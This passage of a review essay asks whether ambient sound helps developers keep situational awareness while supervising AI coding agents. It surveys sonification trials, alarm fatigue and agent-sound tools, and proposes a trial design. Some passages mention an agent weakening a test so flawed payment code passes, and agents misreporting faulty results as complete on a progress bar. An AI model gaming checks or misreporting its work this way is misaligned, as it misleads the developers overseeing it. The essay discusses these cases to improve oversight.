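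The trial was paced more realistically than most, because the experts could do other things for most of an hour before they had to interpret a sound. But the sound came in hourly bulletins rather than continuously, and the experts heard only a few minutes of it in a working day. The trial also compared the four versions only with one another, so it couldn't show how the experts would have done with their usual screens alone.

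The second trial used a continuous forest soundscape to monitor a company's internet network. Rain grew denser as the network became more abnormal, and birds, insects and other noises indicated the cause. Thunder sounded when the algorithm classified an attack as real. The thunder is an auditory alert, so a listener who reacts to it may have learned nothing from the rain. To find out what the continuous sounds contribute, researchers would have to compare the complete soundscape with the thunder alone.

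Lenzi and colleagues hope that people who listen for long enough will learn to predict attacks and recognise when the algorithm is wrong. This is plausible, since an experienced listener might notice that the rain usually builds up in a particular way before an attack. But they present this idea as a long-term hypothesis, and testing it would take months of listening.

### Designers as their own examiners

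In nearly all of these trials, the people who designed the sound also designed the test. Designers naturally choose tasks that suit their system and problems that it can represent, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Axon and colleagues, for instance, chose four attacks that each produced a distinct change in the music. An attack that used familiar addresses and normal traffic volumes might have made no audible difference, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers could try to "sound normal".

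Involving future users can make a sound more useful, but it doesn't replace an independent test. Hu and colleagues developed their sensor monitor with two chemists who would use it, two experts in sonification and a sound designer. Such a group can spot an irritating echo or a confusing cue, as this one did, but its members know too much about the design to represent new users. Lenzi, Terenghi and Moreno-Fernandez-de-Leceta (2020), in *A design-driven sonification process for supporting expert users in real-time anomaly detection*, complain that the field has no shared procedure for testing whether a sound suits real work. As a result, each team tends to use its own task and measure of success, which makes the findings hard to combine.

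Small trials also make failures difficult to interpret. If a soundscape does no better than a screen among ten or twenty people, the sound may be useless, or the trial may have been too small to show a modest benefit. In a pilot study, *Towards Interactive Sonification in Monitoring of Dynamic Processes*, Rönnberg (2019) found that all the sounds he tried were generally useful for hearing when and where simulated data strayed furthest from normal. This is a sensible first step, but the field has many such early studies and few larger trials that follow them up.

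### Noticing, understanding and predicting

Sound has clearly helped people with Level 1 of Endsley's model, perception. Whether it has raised awareness above that level depends on what a trial asked people to report and what else they had to do at the time:

| Trial | Did people have another task? | Was there a comparison without the continuous sound? | What did it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production line, Hildebrandt and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whether people intervened well |
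| 3D printer, Poret and colleagues | Yes | No | Detection |
| Bottling plant, Gaver and colleagues | No | Yes | How people ran the plant |
| Breathing sounds, Watson and Sanderson | Yes | Yes | Awareness of the patient's state |
| Network attacks, Axon and colleagues | No | No | Detection and naming the attack |
| Water network, Lenzi and colleagues | Between bulletins | No | Detection, seriousness and location |

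Watson and Sanderson's trial provides the best evidence that continuous sound helps with Level 2, comprehension. Knowing that a patient is breathing more slowly and retaining more carbon dioxide is close to understanding what is happening. But the participants were anaesthetists with years of training to help them interpret the sound, so their results may not apply to people who are less familiar with the process they are monitoring.

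Naming a network attack also takes more than noticing that something has changed, but participants had just learned four sounds and their names. They didn't have to work out what the attacker wanted, which machines were at risk or whether the algorithm had made a mistake. Someone who has learned that low clarinet notes mean a flood attack can give the right answer without understanding much about the situation.

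The production-line experiment is harder to classify because people who intervene at better moments may understand the process better, or the sound may only prompt them to look at a display that shows what to do. Hildebrandt and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by stopping the simulation at random times and asking participants about the machines, as in SAGAT.

The most recent experiment on awareness and non-visual displays (Wang et al., 2026) used a vibrating vest, so it isn't evidence about continuous sound.

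There is very little evidence on whether sound helps with Level 3, projection. The researchers mostly measured how people responded to a change that had already begun, and the buffer levels in the production-line experiment did not indicate that listeners acted earlier. A direct test would have people listen to a process that was still within its normal range but heading toward a problem, and ask them what would happen in the next few minutes. If listeners answered better than people with the same display and ordinary alerts, that would show that sound can help people anticipate problems.

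## When does sound tire, annoy or go unheard?

People in trials of monitoring by ear usually listen for a few minutes, but a developer supervising agents would have the sound on for most of the working day. Four problems could arise in that time. She might dislike the sound and turn it off (annoyance). It might make her own work worse, even if she likes it (disruption). If it stays much the same for hours, she might stop noticing it (habituation). And if it keeps going off for no good reason, she might still hear it but respond slowly or not at all (alarm fatigue). Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a more varied sound may be less annoying but more disruptive.

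### A soundscape that worked but wasn't liked

Some of the best evidence on annoyance comes from a study of the forest soundscape that helped people monitor a simulated production line. In *Optimizing Aesthetics and Precision in Sonification for Peripheral Process-Monitoring*, Hermann, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2015) asked the 18 participants how far they agreed with statements about the sound after ten minutes' use. On a scale from 0 (do not agree at all) to 10 (fully agree), average agreement was 6.7 for statements that the sound was informative, 5.0 for disturbing and 4.3 for pleasing.

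Disturbance ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If they followed a bell curve, about one person in six would have given a rating above 7. One participant said he would "go crazy" if he had to listen for longer, while comments from two others suggested that the sounds would become less distracting with practice. People heard the forest soundscape together with ordinary alarms, and the published ratings don't cover the alarms alone, so we can't tell whether people minded the forest more than the alerts it was meant to improve on.

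Hermann and colleagues attribute much of the problem to repetition. Every step a machine completed triggered the same short sound, and machines repeat their steps, so the forest sounded much more regular than a real one. In the redesign, each machine has a recording several minutes long, and the data alter how it sounds. Listeners can still hear that a machine is heading for trouble but can no longer hear each step, a detail the designers gave up to make the sound easier to live with. They also made a version from musical motifs and another from jungle recordings.

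They had not yet tested any of these with users. They expected all three to be more pleasant than the original, but thought the musical one would become disturbing sooner. Rönnberg, by contrast, repeats an argument that well-designed musical sounds might reduce fatigue and annoyance in long-term monitoring, but his pilot study didn't test this either.

Research on city noise gives some support for adding variety. Özcan, Mora and colleagues (2025) report in *Sound AI* that a moderate diversity of sounds can reduce annoyance, while too much or too little increases discomfort. This finding may not apply to people supervising AI agents, because they have to remember things while they listen and people walking down a street don't.

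### How changing sound disrupts memory

In a typical memory experiment, people see a short list of digits or letters and then recall it in order. They do worse if sound is playing in the background, even though the experimenter has told them to ignore it. This irrelevant-sound effect can increase errors by up to 50%, according to *Hemispheric specialization in selective attention and short-term memory* (2013).

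The effect is largest when the sound keeps changing. A voice repeating "A, B, A, B" usually does more harm than one repeating "A, A, A, A". Changing tones, instrumental music and office noise can have the same effect as speech. One explanation is that the brain automatically tracks the order of sounds, which interferes with remembering the order of a list. Steady sound also seems to make recall slightly worse. In an experiment with 21 people in *Doubts About the Role of Rehearsal in the Irrelevant Sound Effect* (2021), recall scores were about 10% lower with changing sound than in quiet, and about 6% lower with steady sound.

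*Task-specific auditory distraction in serial recall and mental arithmetic* (Kattner, Hanl and colleagues, 2022) examined which kinds of work suffer from distracting sound. In the first of three experiments, 31 people either memorised eight digits in order or added and subtracted numbers in their heads. Meanwhile, a male voice on their headphones repeated one letter or read out random letters. Sometimes a female voice unexpectedly spoke one of the letters.

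Across the three experiments, changing letters made people worse at recalling digits in order but generally not at arithmetic. The unexpected voice did not reliably affect recall or simple sums, but it disrupted a harder arithmetic task, in which people also had to remember pairs of items. Kattner and colleagues concluded that changing sound interferes specifically with keeping things in order, whereas a surprising sound can draw attention away from any sufficiently demanding task.

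If so, a constantly changing soundscape should do the most harm when a developer has to hold a sequence in her head, such as the order in which parts of a program run or the next five changes she plans to make. It should matter less when the sequence is on her screen. Warning sounds are meant to be surprising, so they would probably disrupt her work most when she is absorbed in something difficult. Keeping track of order can't be the whole explanation, though, because background speech has also disrupted reading and proofreading in some experiments.

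These findings make it less reassuring that the forest soundscape in the production-line trial, *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, did not significantly affect people's main task, because the task was adding numbers. Changing sound tends not to disrupt that kind of work.

In *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) had computer science students work with and without noise. In the first experiment, 55 students studied diagrams of a planned feature, such as buying a theatre ticket, and answered questions about it. Noise made no significant difference. In the second, 42 of the same students tried to fix faults in two small Java programs, and they did significantly worse with noise.

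Fixing a fault often means following a chain of events through the code, so the result fits the idea that work that depends on order suffers most. But the second task also lasted an hour rather than half an hour, and may have been harder. Noise, which Romano and colleagues define as unwanted sound, may also do more harm than a quiet soundscape someone has chosen.

A designer may be able to reduce the disruption by choosing which property of the sound to vary. *Irrelevant music* (2020) reports that sounds of varying loudness don't impair recall more than sounds of constant loudness. A soundscape that grew louder as agents became busier might therefore interfere less than one that rose in pitch, though loudness conveys quantities only roughly.

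Monitoring without sound also has a drawback, because the developer must keep looking away from her work. In the production-line results in *Supplementary Material Part A*, people who had only the visual display in the last part of the session did significantly worse at arithmetic than people who had it earlier. The researchers suggest that switching between screens may have been responsible. With 18 participants, each of these groups was small, so the result is only a reason to measure tiredness in a longer trial.

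### Ceasing to notice

Repetition makes sound less disruptive. Kattner and colleagues cite experiments in which the same irrelevant speech harmed recall less and less as it was repeated. On one account, the brain learns to predict the sound and attends to it only when the prediction fails. Romano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Szalma and Hancock in which short exposures to noise did more harm than long ones. This also suggests that people adapt.

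Designers therefore want some habituation. Participants in the production-line trial set each sound slightly louder than the quietest level they could consciously hear. Hermann and colleagues intended the soundscape to almost "disappear" while all was well and to become noticeable when a machine needed attention. Unlike a vigilance decrement, tuning out a steady sound does a developer no harm in itself.

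The risk is that she will also tune out a change, which seems most likely when the change is slow. If an agent gradually slows down over 40 minutes and the rain thins by a few drops at a time, each minute sounds much like the one before, and the brain's prediction could adjust along with the rain without ever failing. Even listeners who were concentrating took longest to notice the network problem in which the music gradually faded. If slow changes do go unheard, continuous sound loses much of its advantage over alerts, which handle gradual deterioration badly.

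An occasional reminder, such as a brief return to full volume every half hour, might help people notice how far the sound had drifted, but it would also add another interruption.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff have the most experience of working among sounds that usually don't matter. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) spent 31 days recording every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units with 77 beds. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

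Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

An alarm is "actionable" if staff are expected to act on it within a certain time. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites estimates that between 72% and 99% of monitor alarms are not actionable. Such an alarm can still be valid, for example when a patient's oxygen level falls below the limit but recovers within seconds, and a better sensor would not remove it. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false.

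Drew and colleagues write that staff come to hear the alarms as "background noise", and may silence them without checking the patient or disable them permanently. In a case they recount, widely reported in 2010, a hospital patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

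Responding more slowly to an unreliable alarm is partly a sensible adjustment. A nurse who ran to every alarm would spend most of the shift with patients who didn't need her and have less time for those who did. Similarly, when developers handle permission requests, approval fatigue is hard to distinguish from a justified belief that most requests are harmless.

Hospitals have tried to reduce the number of alarms, with mixed results:

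- **Wider limits.** Ferreira and colleagues describe a children's unit that widened its heart-rate and breathing limits by about 15% and cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43%. In another study they reviewed, alarms became more frequent after staff adjusted the limits to each patient. They also cite a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect of such programmes on the number of alarms.
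- **Delays.** *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) estimated what would happen if monitors had looser limits and waited ten more seconds before sounding. Low-oxygen alarms would fall by at most 55%, low-blood-pressure alarms by 72% and slow-heartbeat alarms by 97%. But the data could not show which patients would have recovered in the meantime and which would have got worse.
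- **Training.** In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before training and 47% afterwards. So even trained nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to answer more than half.
- **Reminders.** *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) found that response times were 15% to 23% shorter in a group that used the reminder.

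It isn't clear that such gains last or that patients benefit. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme, assessed at 12 and 24 weeks, that made three units slightly quieter. The improvement held up less well at follow-up, and was smaller once the researchers allowed for how busy the units were. Ferreira and colleagues note that studies of alarm management have rarely measured what happened to patients.

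All of this evidence is about alerts, so it doesn't show that rain that slowly grows heavier would tire people in the same way. But most monitoring soundscapes also include warning sounds, and a developer could learn to ignore an owl call used as a warning, just as nurses learn to ignore beeps.

### Why most alerts about agents could be false

Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps are faulty, and that a detector catches 90% of the faulty steps but also flags 10% of the correct ones. Most of its alerts would be false.

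In 1,000 steps, 20 are faulty and the detector flags 18 of them. The other 980 are correct and it flags 98 of those. The developer therefore gets 116 alerts, of which 18 are real:

share of alerts that are real = 18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The detector makes so many false alerts because there are 49 times as many correct steps as faulty ones, so even a small error rate on correct steps adds up. The table shows what happens if one of the figures changes:

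| Faulty steps | Share of faulty steps caught | Share of correct steps flagged | Alerts per 1,000 steps | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 116 | 16% |
| 2% | 100% | 10% | 118 | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 10% | 104 | 4% |

Flagging fewer correct steps would help far more than catching every fault, which would make little difference. In practice, though, a stricter detector would probably also miss more faults. The most troubling case for the future is the last row, where agents improve but the detector doesn't. The developer gets almost as many alerts, but a much smaller share of them are real. She would then have good reason to stop listening, even though faults would be rare enough to surprise her.

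The number of alerts matters as well as the share. Six agents that each take 20 steps a minute would complete 1,000 steps in just over eight minutes, and the detector in the first row would sound about 14 times a minute. If each check took 30 seconds, the developer would need almost an hour to check the alerts from those eight minutes. Even the detector that flags 1% of correct steps would sound about three times a minute.

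A designer could replace separate alerts with rain that gets heavier as the detector flags more steps. This would spare the developer 14 interruptions a minute, but about five in six flags would still be false alarms, and she would have to judge by ear whether heavier rain meant a real problem. The rain would be most useful if faults came in clusters, because a run of flagged steps would then stand out from the usual scattered false alarms.

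### Easy to ignore or hard to ignore

Making a sound harder to ignore reduces the risk that people will miss it when it matters, but it will also intrude more when it doesn't. The 3D-printer trial showed signs of this trade-off. In the cola-plant simulation, people found the sound of breaking bottles extremely hard to ignore.

One compromise is a sound that is quiet in normal conditions and prominent in bad ones. This requires software that can tell the two apart, which brings back the problem of false alerts. The volume must also suit the room throughout the day, and a level that a developer can just hear at nine in the morning may be inaudible when the office fills up and too loud once everyone has gone home. If she gets used to the sound and turns it up to compensate, it becomes more annoying.

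Programmers seem to want sound in small amounts. In interviews for *LipCoder* (2026), a voice-enabled coding toolkit with features designed mainly for blind users, sighted programmers liked hearing the progress of a long-running job because they could leave the screen. They generally rejected functions that required continuous, focused listening, and several said that reading is faster than listening. A soundscape is supposed to work without such concentration, but a developer who has to stop and listen to work out what has changed may reject it for the same reason.

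### Offices, headphones and hearing loss

A soundscape played on loudspeakers in a shared office would disrupt the developer's colleagues, who wouldn't know what the rain meant. Colleagues might also have agents and soundscapes of their own, and two people using the same forest sounds could easily respond to each other's woodpeckers. Hermann and colleagues point out that people might also mistake real birds outside for part of the display.

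Romano and colleagues cite an older study of 166 professionals, in which DeMarco and Lister linked quiet, roomy workplaces to productivity up to 2.6 times as high. The programmers judged the noise levels themselves, and companies with good offices may also attract better programmers, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

Headphones keep the sound private, but many people wear them for other reasons. In *Overwhelmed software developers* (2024), one developer described sometimes wearing ear protection to concentrate. Someone who wants silence while working is unlikely to welcome ambient sound such as birdsong. Headphones can also make it harder to hear a colleague or a fire alarm.

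Other developers wear headphones to listen to music. Instrumental music can also disrupt memory for sequences, so they may already accept some disruption from background sound. But music would easily drown out a soundscape designed to be barely audible. Mixing the data into listeners' own music, as WebMelody did, would avoid this, although they might then mistake part of a song for a signal.

Age-related hearing loss usually affects high-pitched sounds first, so a listener might hear the rain and wind but miss the crickets. Someone who is deaf in one ear can't use left and right to tell agents apart. Blind programmers often have good reasons to use sound, but many already listen to a screen reader, and a soundscape would compete with its speech. Designers could let each user choose the pitch and volume of every sound, and offer the same information on a screen or through vibration.

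Trials tend to avoid these complications. Rönnberg's 15 participants all reported normal hearing and listened on headphones in a quiet office. This is a reasonable way to test whether people can hear a difference between sounds, but it gives little idea of who could use the sounds at work.

### After the first ten minutes

There is very little evidence about how people respond to a monitoring soundscape over weeks. Anaesthetists have used the pulse oximeter's changing tone for decades, so people can work with a continuous sound for a long time. But that tone is about the patient in front of them, whose care is their main task. Experts in the water-network trial tested sounds over two weeks, but heard only short hourly bulletins. The hospital programmes lasted months, but they aimed to reduce sound.

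No published trial appears to have followed people who used a continuous soundscape for weeks while doing other work at a desk. Such a trial would need to record how often people muted the sound as well as what they noticed, because a muted soundscape can't help them. Hermann and colleagues acknowledge that annoyance may change with time. One of their participants expected the forest soundscape to drive them crazy, and only a longer trial could show whether most people would feel the same way or get used to it.

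## Would sound help the supervisors of AI agents?

### Tools that already exist

Programmers have built several ways to hear Claude Code at work. Most rely on hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at events such as a file edit or the end of a task. The simplest play a sound when an agent finishes. Understanding Data's *Audio Notification Hooks* recommends this to people who run four to six sessions at once, because otherwise they flip through their windows every 30 seconds or leave a finished agent idle for ten minutes. *Hear Your AI Agents Work in Claude Code* describes spoken notices for five agents, with "Research complete" in one voice and "Build succeeded" in another.

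Other tools make sound while the agent is still working. *codevator* plays elevator music that stops when Claude Code needs attention. *claude-sfx* plays a different sound for each of seven kinds of action, including a sonar ping for a search, a pulse for an edit and a burst of noise for a command. A third tool, *thear*, turns the agent's activity into music. According to its maker's page, *Sonifying AI Work*, a tool call triggers a short percussive hit, writing a file makes the sound brighter or duller depending on the file's size, and the end of a task leaves a long echo. The maker built it partly for fun and partly because long stretches with AI tools can feel "dissociative".

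The boldest claim comes from a vendor, VIBEnet, whose *Listen to your agents* argues that "the fleet you cannot watch is the one you can hear". It reasons that many agents produce more information than anyone can watch, that people notice changes in rhythm while doing something else, and that sound can therefore tell them when to open the dashboard. The first point is right, since three agents can write code far faster than one person can read it. But VIBEnet's evidence for the rest is a browser demonstration in which one prepared run plays as audio beside a visual pulse and a log. This shows that software can turn a run into sound, but not whether a busy listener would notice anything in it.

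*The Sonification Engine* is a draft specification for continuous sound from an agent that trades cryptocurrency for 12 to 24 hours at a time. It tries to avoid the monotony that bothered listeners in the forest soundscape trial. Three musical loops last 17, 23 and 31 beats, so they line up again only after 17 × 23 × 31 = 12,121 beats, which takes more than 50 hours at the calm-market tempo of four beats a minute. Each scheduled note has only a 70% chance of playing, and the brightness and echo drift over cycles of two, three and five hours, regardless of what the agent is doing. As a result, a listener who hears the sound darken over an hour can't tell whether the agent is in trouble or the change is just part of a cycle.

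Some people would rather have something to look at. Agent Buddy's *A desk buddy for your AI coding agents* describes an animated character on a small round screen that looks busy while an agent works, tilts its head when one needs approval and celebrates when one finishes. Sounds are optional. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) presents an overview for people with many projects. Agents file a short receipt for each result, and the software checks it against the project's checklist and moves a progress bar. In one example, a receipt for 23 of 30 planned test runs moves the bar from 58.4% to 64.4%. Because the agent writes the receipt, it could presumably also move the bar by reporting a faulty result as complete.

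### The nearest trial

No published trial appears to have compared people supervising AI agents with and without continuous sound. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with 30 participants who did two-digit sums while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to put two wrong scores in each column. A correct entry earned participants three points and a wrong one lost them twelve, so they had good reason to check.

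Participants supervised the agent through three interfaces. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a small window, always in view, with a text summary of what the agent was doing. The third, Sidekick, also showed a screenshot in the small window and changed the window's colour when the agent ran into trouble. When participants returned to the agent, Sidekick gave them a spoken and visual recap of what the agent had done.

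| Average per session | Chat only | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent on the agent per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

Sidekick significantly improved people's results on the spreadsheet and had no significant effect on the sums. The differences in switching and watching were not significant, so people apparently caught more errors without looking more often or for longer.

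This is encouraging for ambient displays, but it is little evidence about sound. Sidekick was silent while the agent ran in the background. It used speech for the recaps, and speech and sound effects when the participant was watching the agent. Participants may also have given the colours too much credit. A second AI model looked for errors by comparing screenshots taken before and after each action, and the window turned yellow only after more than three errors in a row. Two wrong scores wouldn't normally have turned it yellow, so the recaps may have done more than the colours to expose them.

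The text window never changed colour, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine". People did no better with it than with chat alone. A soundscape could reassure listeners in the same way if it kept playing gentle rain while an agent made a plausible mistake.

### What sound could convey at each level

**Perception (Level 1).** Sound is well suited to signalling that an agent is busy, stuck or waiting. Software can record all three states, and developers told Long and colleagues that they failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer. Sound would only be a first step, though, because a chime can signal that an agent has a question but can't convey the question itself. The dashboard that Long and colleagues designed shows the question in a thought bubble on the agent's blinking card.

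Continuous sound could also reveal effort that a status label doesn't show. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The pilot hadn't known about the engine, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before recovering. A sound that tracked how much the autopilot was compensating might have revealed the problem earlier. Similarly, a listener could hear whether an agent is making steady progress or trying the same repair for the ninth time, while the agent's row shows "working" in both cases.

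**Comprehension (Level 2).** With practice, a developer might learn what some patterns usually mean. In claude-sfx, an agent starting a task might produce mostly sonar pings as it searches the project, then pulses as it edits. If she heard pulses alternating with bursts for twenty minutes, she might infer that the agent was repeating the same steps without making progress. That inference goes beyond noticing a sound because it draws on a mental model of how agents work. But a long, difficult and sensible repair could sound much the same, so she would still have to look at what the agent was doing.

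She can't tell from the sound of activity alone whether the code does what she asked. In the double-charging example, claude-sfx would play the same kind of pulse when the agent weakened the test as when it edited the payment code, so the run would sound as if the agent had actually fixed the code on its second attempt. thear wouldn't help much either, because changing "exactly once" to "at least once" makes the file only one character longer.

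Someone has to compare the work with the requirement to catch such a mistake. One participant in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as it was supposed to. The participant reported, "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed." The agent's activity would not have revealed the mistake.

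A separate monitor might spot the weakened test and trigger a sound. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests how well monitoring software finds important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the requirements with an assumption or departing from an instruction. The sound would be only as reliable as the monitor. The benchmark also requires monitors to locate the evidence so that the user can verify it, and the developer would need to see that evidence on her screen.

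Trading is an easier case because the market soon shows whether a prediction was right. The specification for the trading agent therefore calls for a pitched click when a prediction comes true and a burst of noise when one fails. The nearest equivalent for the payment fix is a customer complaining about a double charge, which would happen only after the code was in use.

**Projection (Level 3).** A developer who knows an agent's usual rhythm might guess that it will soon finish or get stuck. VIBEnet promises that operators will hear "a warning forming", but its demonstration doesn't test this. It is much harder to foresee that a weak test will let the next release charge customers twice. That depends on understanding the code and how the company releases it, and sound that tracks an agent's commands contains no information about either.

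### Information without control

The strongest objection to ambient sound is that it may address the wrong cause. Sound gives people more feedback, but Endsley and Kiris attributed the poor comprehension in their navigation experiment to passive processing.

Sound might also help with vigilance, because a listener doesn't have to watch a display. But it would not reduce passive processing, because a developer who listens to an agent is still not making its decisions.

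In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize companies for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe, and they separate two meanings of "loop". In an information loop, a person receives news, as when a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project without normally expecting you to act. In a control loop, the person also sends back instructions that change what the machine does. Every sound tool described here belongs to an information loop. Agent Buddy's makers, for example, state that its "Hooks only notify".

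Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about the information loop, because they describe a loss of awareness. That is a fair reading of what people lost, but in the experiment they lost it after the researchers took them out of the control loop, while the information was still in front of them. Giving supervisors the information again may therefore not restore their understanding.

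Adding a control step doesn't guarantee better supervision either. A hook that blocks an agent's action until the developer approves it would put her in a control loop, but she would still fit Kaber and Endsley's definition of a passive information processor, someone who observes another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them. In Yan's experiment, people who approved or refused every action still let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

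A supervisor with a more active role would make some of the decisions that shape the work. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from Endsley's time as the service's chief scientist, people stay aware more easily when automation gathers information and carries out tasks than when it generates options or chooses between them. The report adds that software works better as a critic of a person's decision than as a source of recommendations. A developer could follow both pieces of advice by writing the payment test herself, asking the agent to criticise it, and then letting the agent write the code but not change the test. This would take up some of the time that agents are supposed to save her.

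Sound could still help despite this objection. The navigation participants had a display in front of them, whereas a developer designing a feature in another window gets no information about her agents between glances at them. Sound could give her some information during those gaps, making her awareness roughly like that of the participants, who knew the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what they meant.

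### Would people look sooner, and would it help?

Supporters of sound can reply that it doesn't have to explain anything. If it gets a developer to look at the right moment, she can work out what is happening from what she sees and what she knows about the code. VIBEnet makes this argument when it says that sound helps people "know when to look".

The reply is convincing when the trouble is visible. A developer who hears that an agent has stalled can look, see why and restart it. In the forest soundscape trial, people intervened late less often at one machine when they could hear the production line. Participants in the Sidekick trial also rated Sidekick better than the other displays for noticing errors in time to intervene.

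Silent defects are a harder test, because most people who miss them have already looked. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They missed or failed to fix it in the other 43, but in only six of those had they relied on the compulsory checks alone. Suppose a sound had prompted a closer look in all six, and every look had led to a fix. The rate would have risen to

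(28 + 6) ÷ 71 ≈ 48%

To reach 55%, participants would have needed 11 more fixes, and at least five of them would have had to come from people who did check but checked the wrong thing, misread the result or couldn't repair the fault. A sound that means "look at this agent" would do little to help with those problems.

The new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seemed to help people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. If a soundscape had the same effect, a developer might feel better informed and accept faulty work with less hesitation.

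These experiments may understate the value of a prompt, because participants were given finished work and told to judge it. In ordinary work, a developer might not open the agent's changes. An early prompt can also save rework, even if she would have found the mistake eventually. But a prompt can only help if the mistake changes the sound.

### A six-week trial

A trial could test these arguments by randomly assigning professional developers to three groups for six weeks. All of them would keep the same coloured list of agents and the same notices on the screen:

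| Group | What they would hear |
|---|---|
| Screen only | Nothing |
| Alerts | A short sound when an agent finishes, fails or needs an answer |
| Soundscape | The same alerts, plus a continuous sound that follows the agents' activity |

Comparing the second and third groups would show what the continuous sound adds. The soundscape group should keep the screen because sound alone may be a poor substitute for it. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, people who received cues only by ear had lower awareness than those who received them through two channels.

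The developers would do their usual work while several agents ran in the background. At ten tasks a day, each developer would give the agents about 300 tasks in 30 working days. The researchers would plant silent defects in six of those tasks and visible failures, such as a stall or a crash, in another six. The study would use a copy of the project so that no planted defect could reach customers. Participants would know that some faults were deliberate, but not which or how many. This would make them somewhat more alert than usual, though less so than in a laboratory session where half the tasks contain a fault.

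Each group should get the same set of defects, because some are much harder to spot than others. The groups would also need the same monitoring software. If only the soundscape group had a monitor that recognised weakened tests, any better results might come from the monitor rather than the sound.

The main measures would be how long the developer took to respond to visible failures, and whether she corrected or rejected work with silent defects instead of accepting it as it was. The researchers should also record how much correct work she rejected, how much of her own work she finished and when she muted the sound. The analysis should keep people who muted it in the soundscape group, because a sound that most people switch off is not much use.

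**Awareness questions.** During each SAGAT freeze, the software would have to stop the sound as well as blank the screen, so that participants couldn't listen for the answers. Besides asking what the passing tests prove, the researchers could ask which agent is waiting for permission and which will need attention in the next ten minutes.

Kaber and Endsley asked their SAGAT questions in separate trials from the automation failures. This stopped the questions from drawing attention to a failure, but it also meant they couldn't compare a person's answers with how she handled the same event. A better compromise here would be to ask questions shortly before a random half of the silent defects came up for review. If people caught more defects when they had been asked questions than when they hadn't, the researchers would know that the questions had prompted them.

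**Sample size.** Suppose that people catch 40% of silent defects with the screen only, close to the 39% in the programming experiment, and that a useful soundscape would raise this to 55%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With an average detection rate of 47.5%, the number of independent tasks in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45)]² ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 173

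The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation covers one comparison between two groups. If the researchers gave equal weight to all three possible comparisons and tightened the significance level to allow for this, they would need 231 tasks in each group.

Six defects met by the same developer aren't independent, because a careful person will tend to catch several. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by

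1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of defects per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With six defects and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. The trial would then need 260 silent defects in each group, or 44 developers, making 132 developers in all. The number depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers want to detect:

| Detection rates to distinguish | Independent tasks per group | Developers per group, with six defects each |
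|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 | 25 |
| 40% and 55% | 173 | 44 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 | 97 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 392 |

The last row could easily apply to the most important comparison, between the soundscape and alerts alone. If detection rose to 50% with alerts alone and 55% with the soundscape, a trial with 44 developers in each group would probably miss the difference.

### What the results would mean

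Sound could fail while Endsley's model succeeds, or the other way round, so it helps to decide beforehand which results would count against each:

| Result | For sound | For Endsley's model |
|---|---|---|
| The soundscape speeds up responses to visible failures but doesn't help with silent defects | Useful for noticing trouble, but not for judging work | Fits the model if perception scores rise and comprehension scores don't |
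| The soundscape does no better than alerts | Counts against continuous sound | Doesn't count against it if awareness is also unchanged |
| Comprehension scores rise, but people catch no more silent defects | Counts against sound as protection from silent defects | Counts against the claim that better awareness improves detection |
| People catch more silent defects, but awareness scores don't change | Counts in favour of sound | Counts against awareness as the explanation |
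| Within each group, people who understand less catch just as many defects | Has no bearing | Counts against using awareness to predict who will fail |
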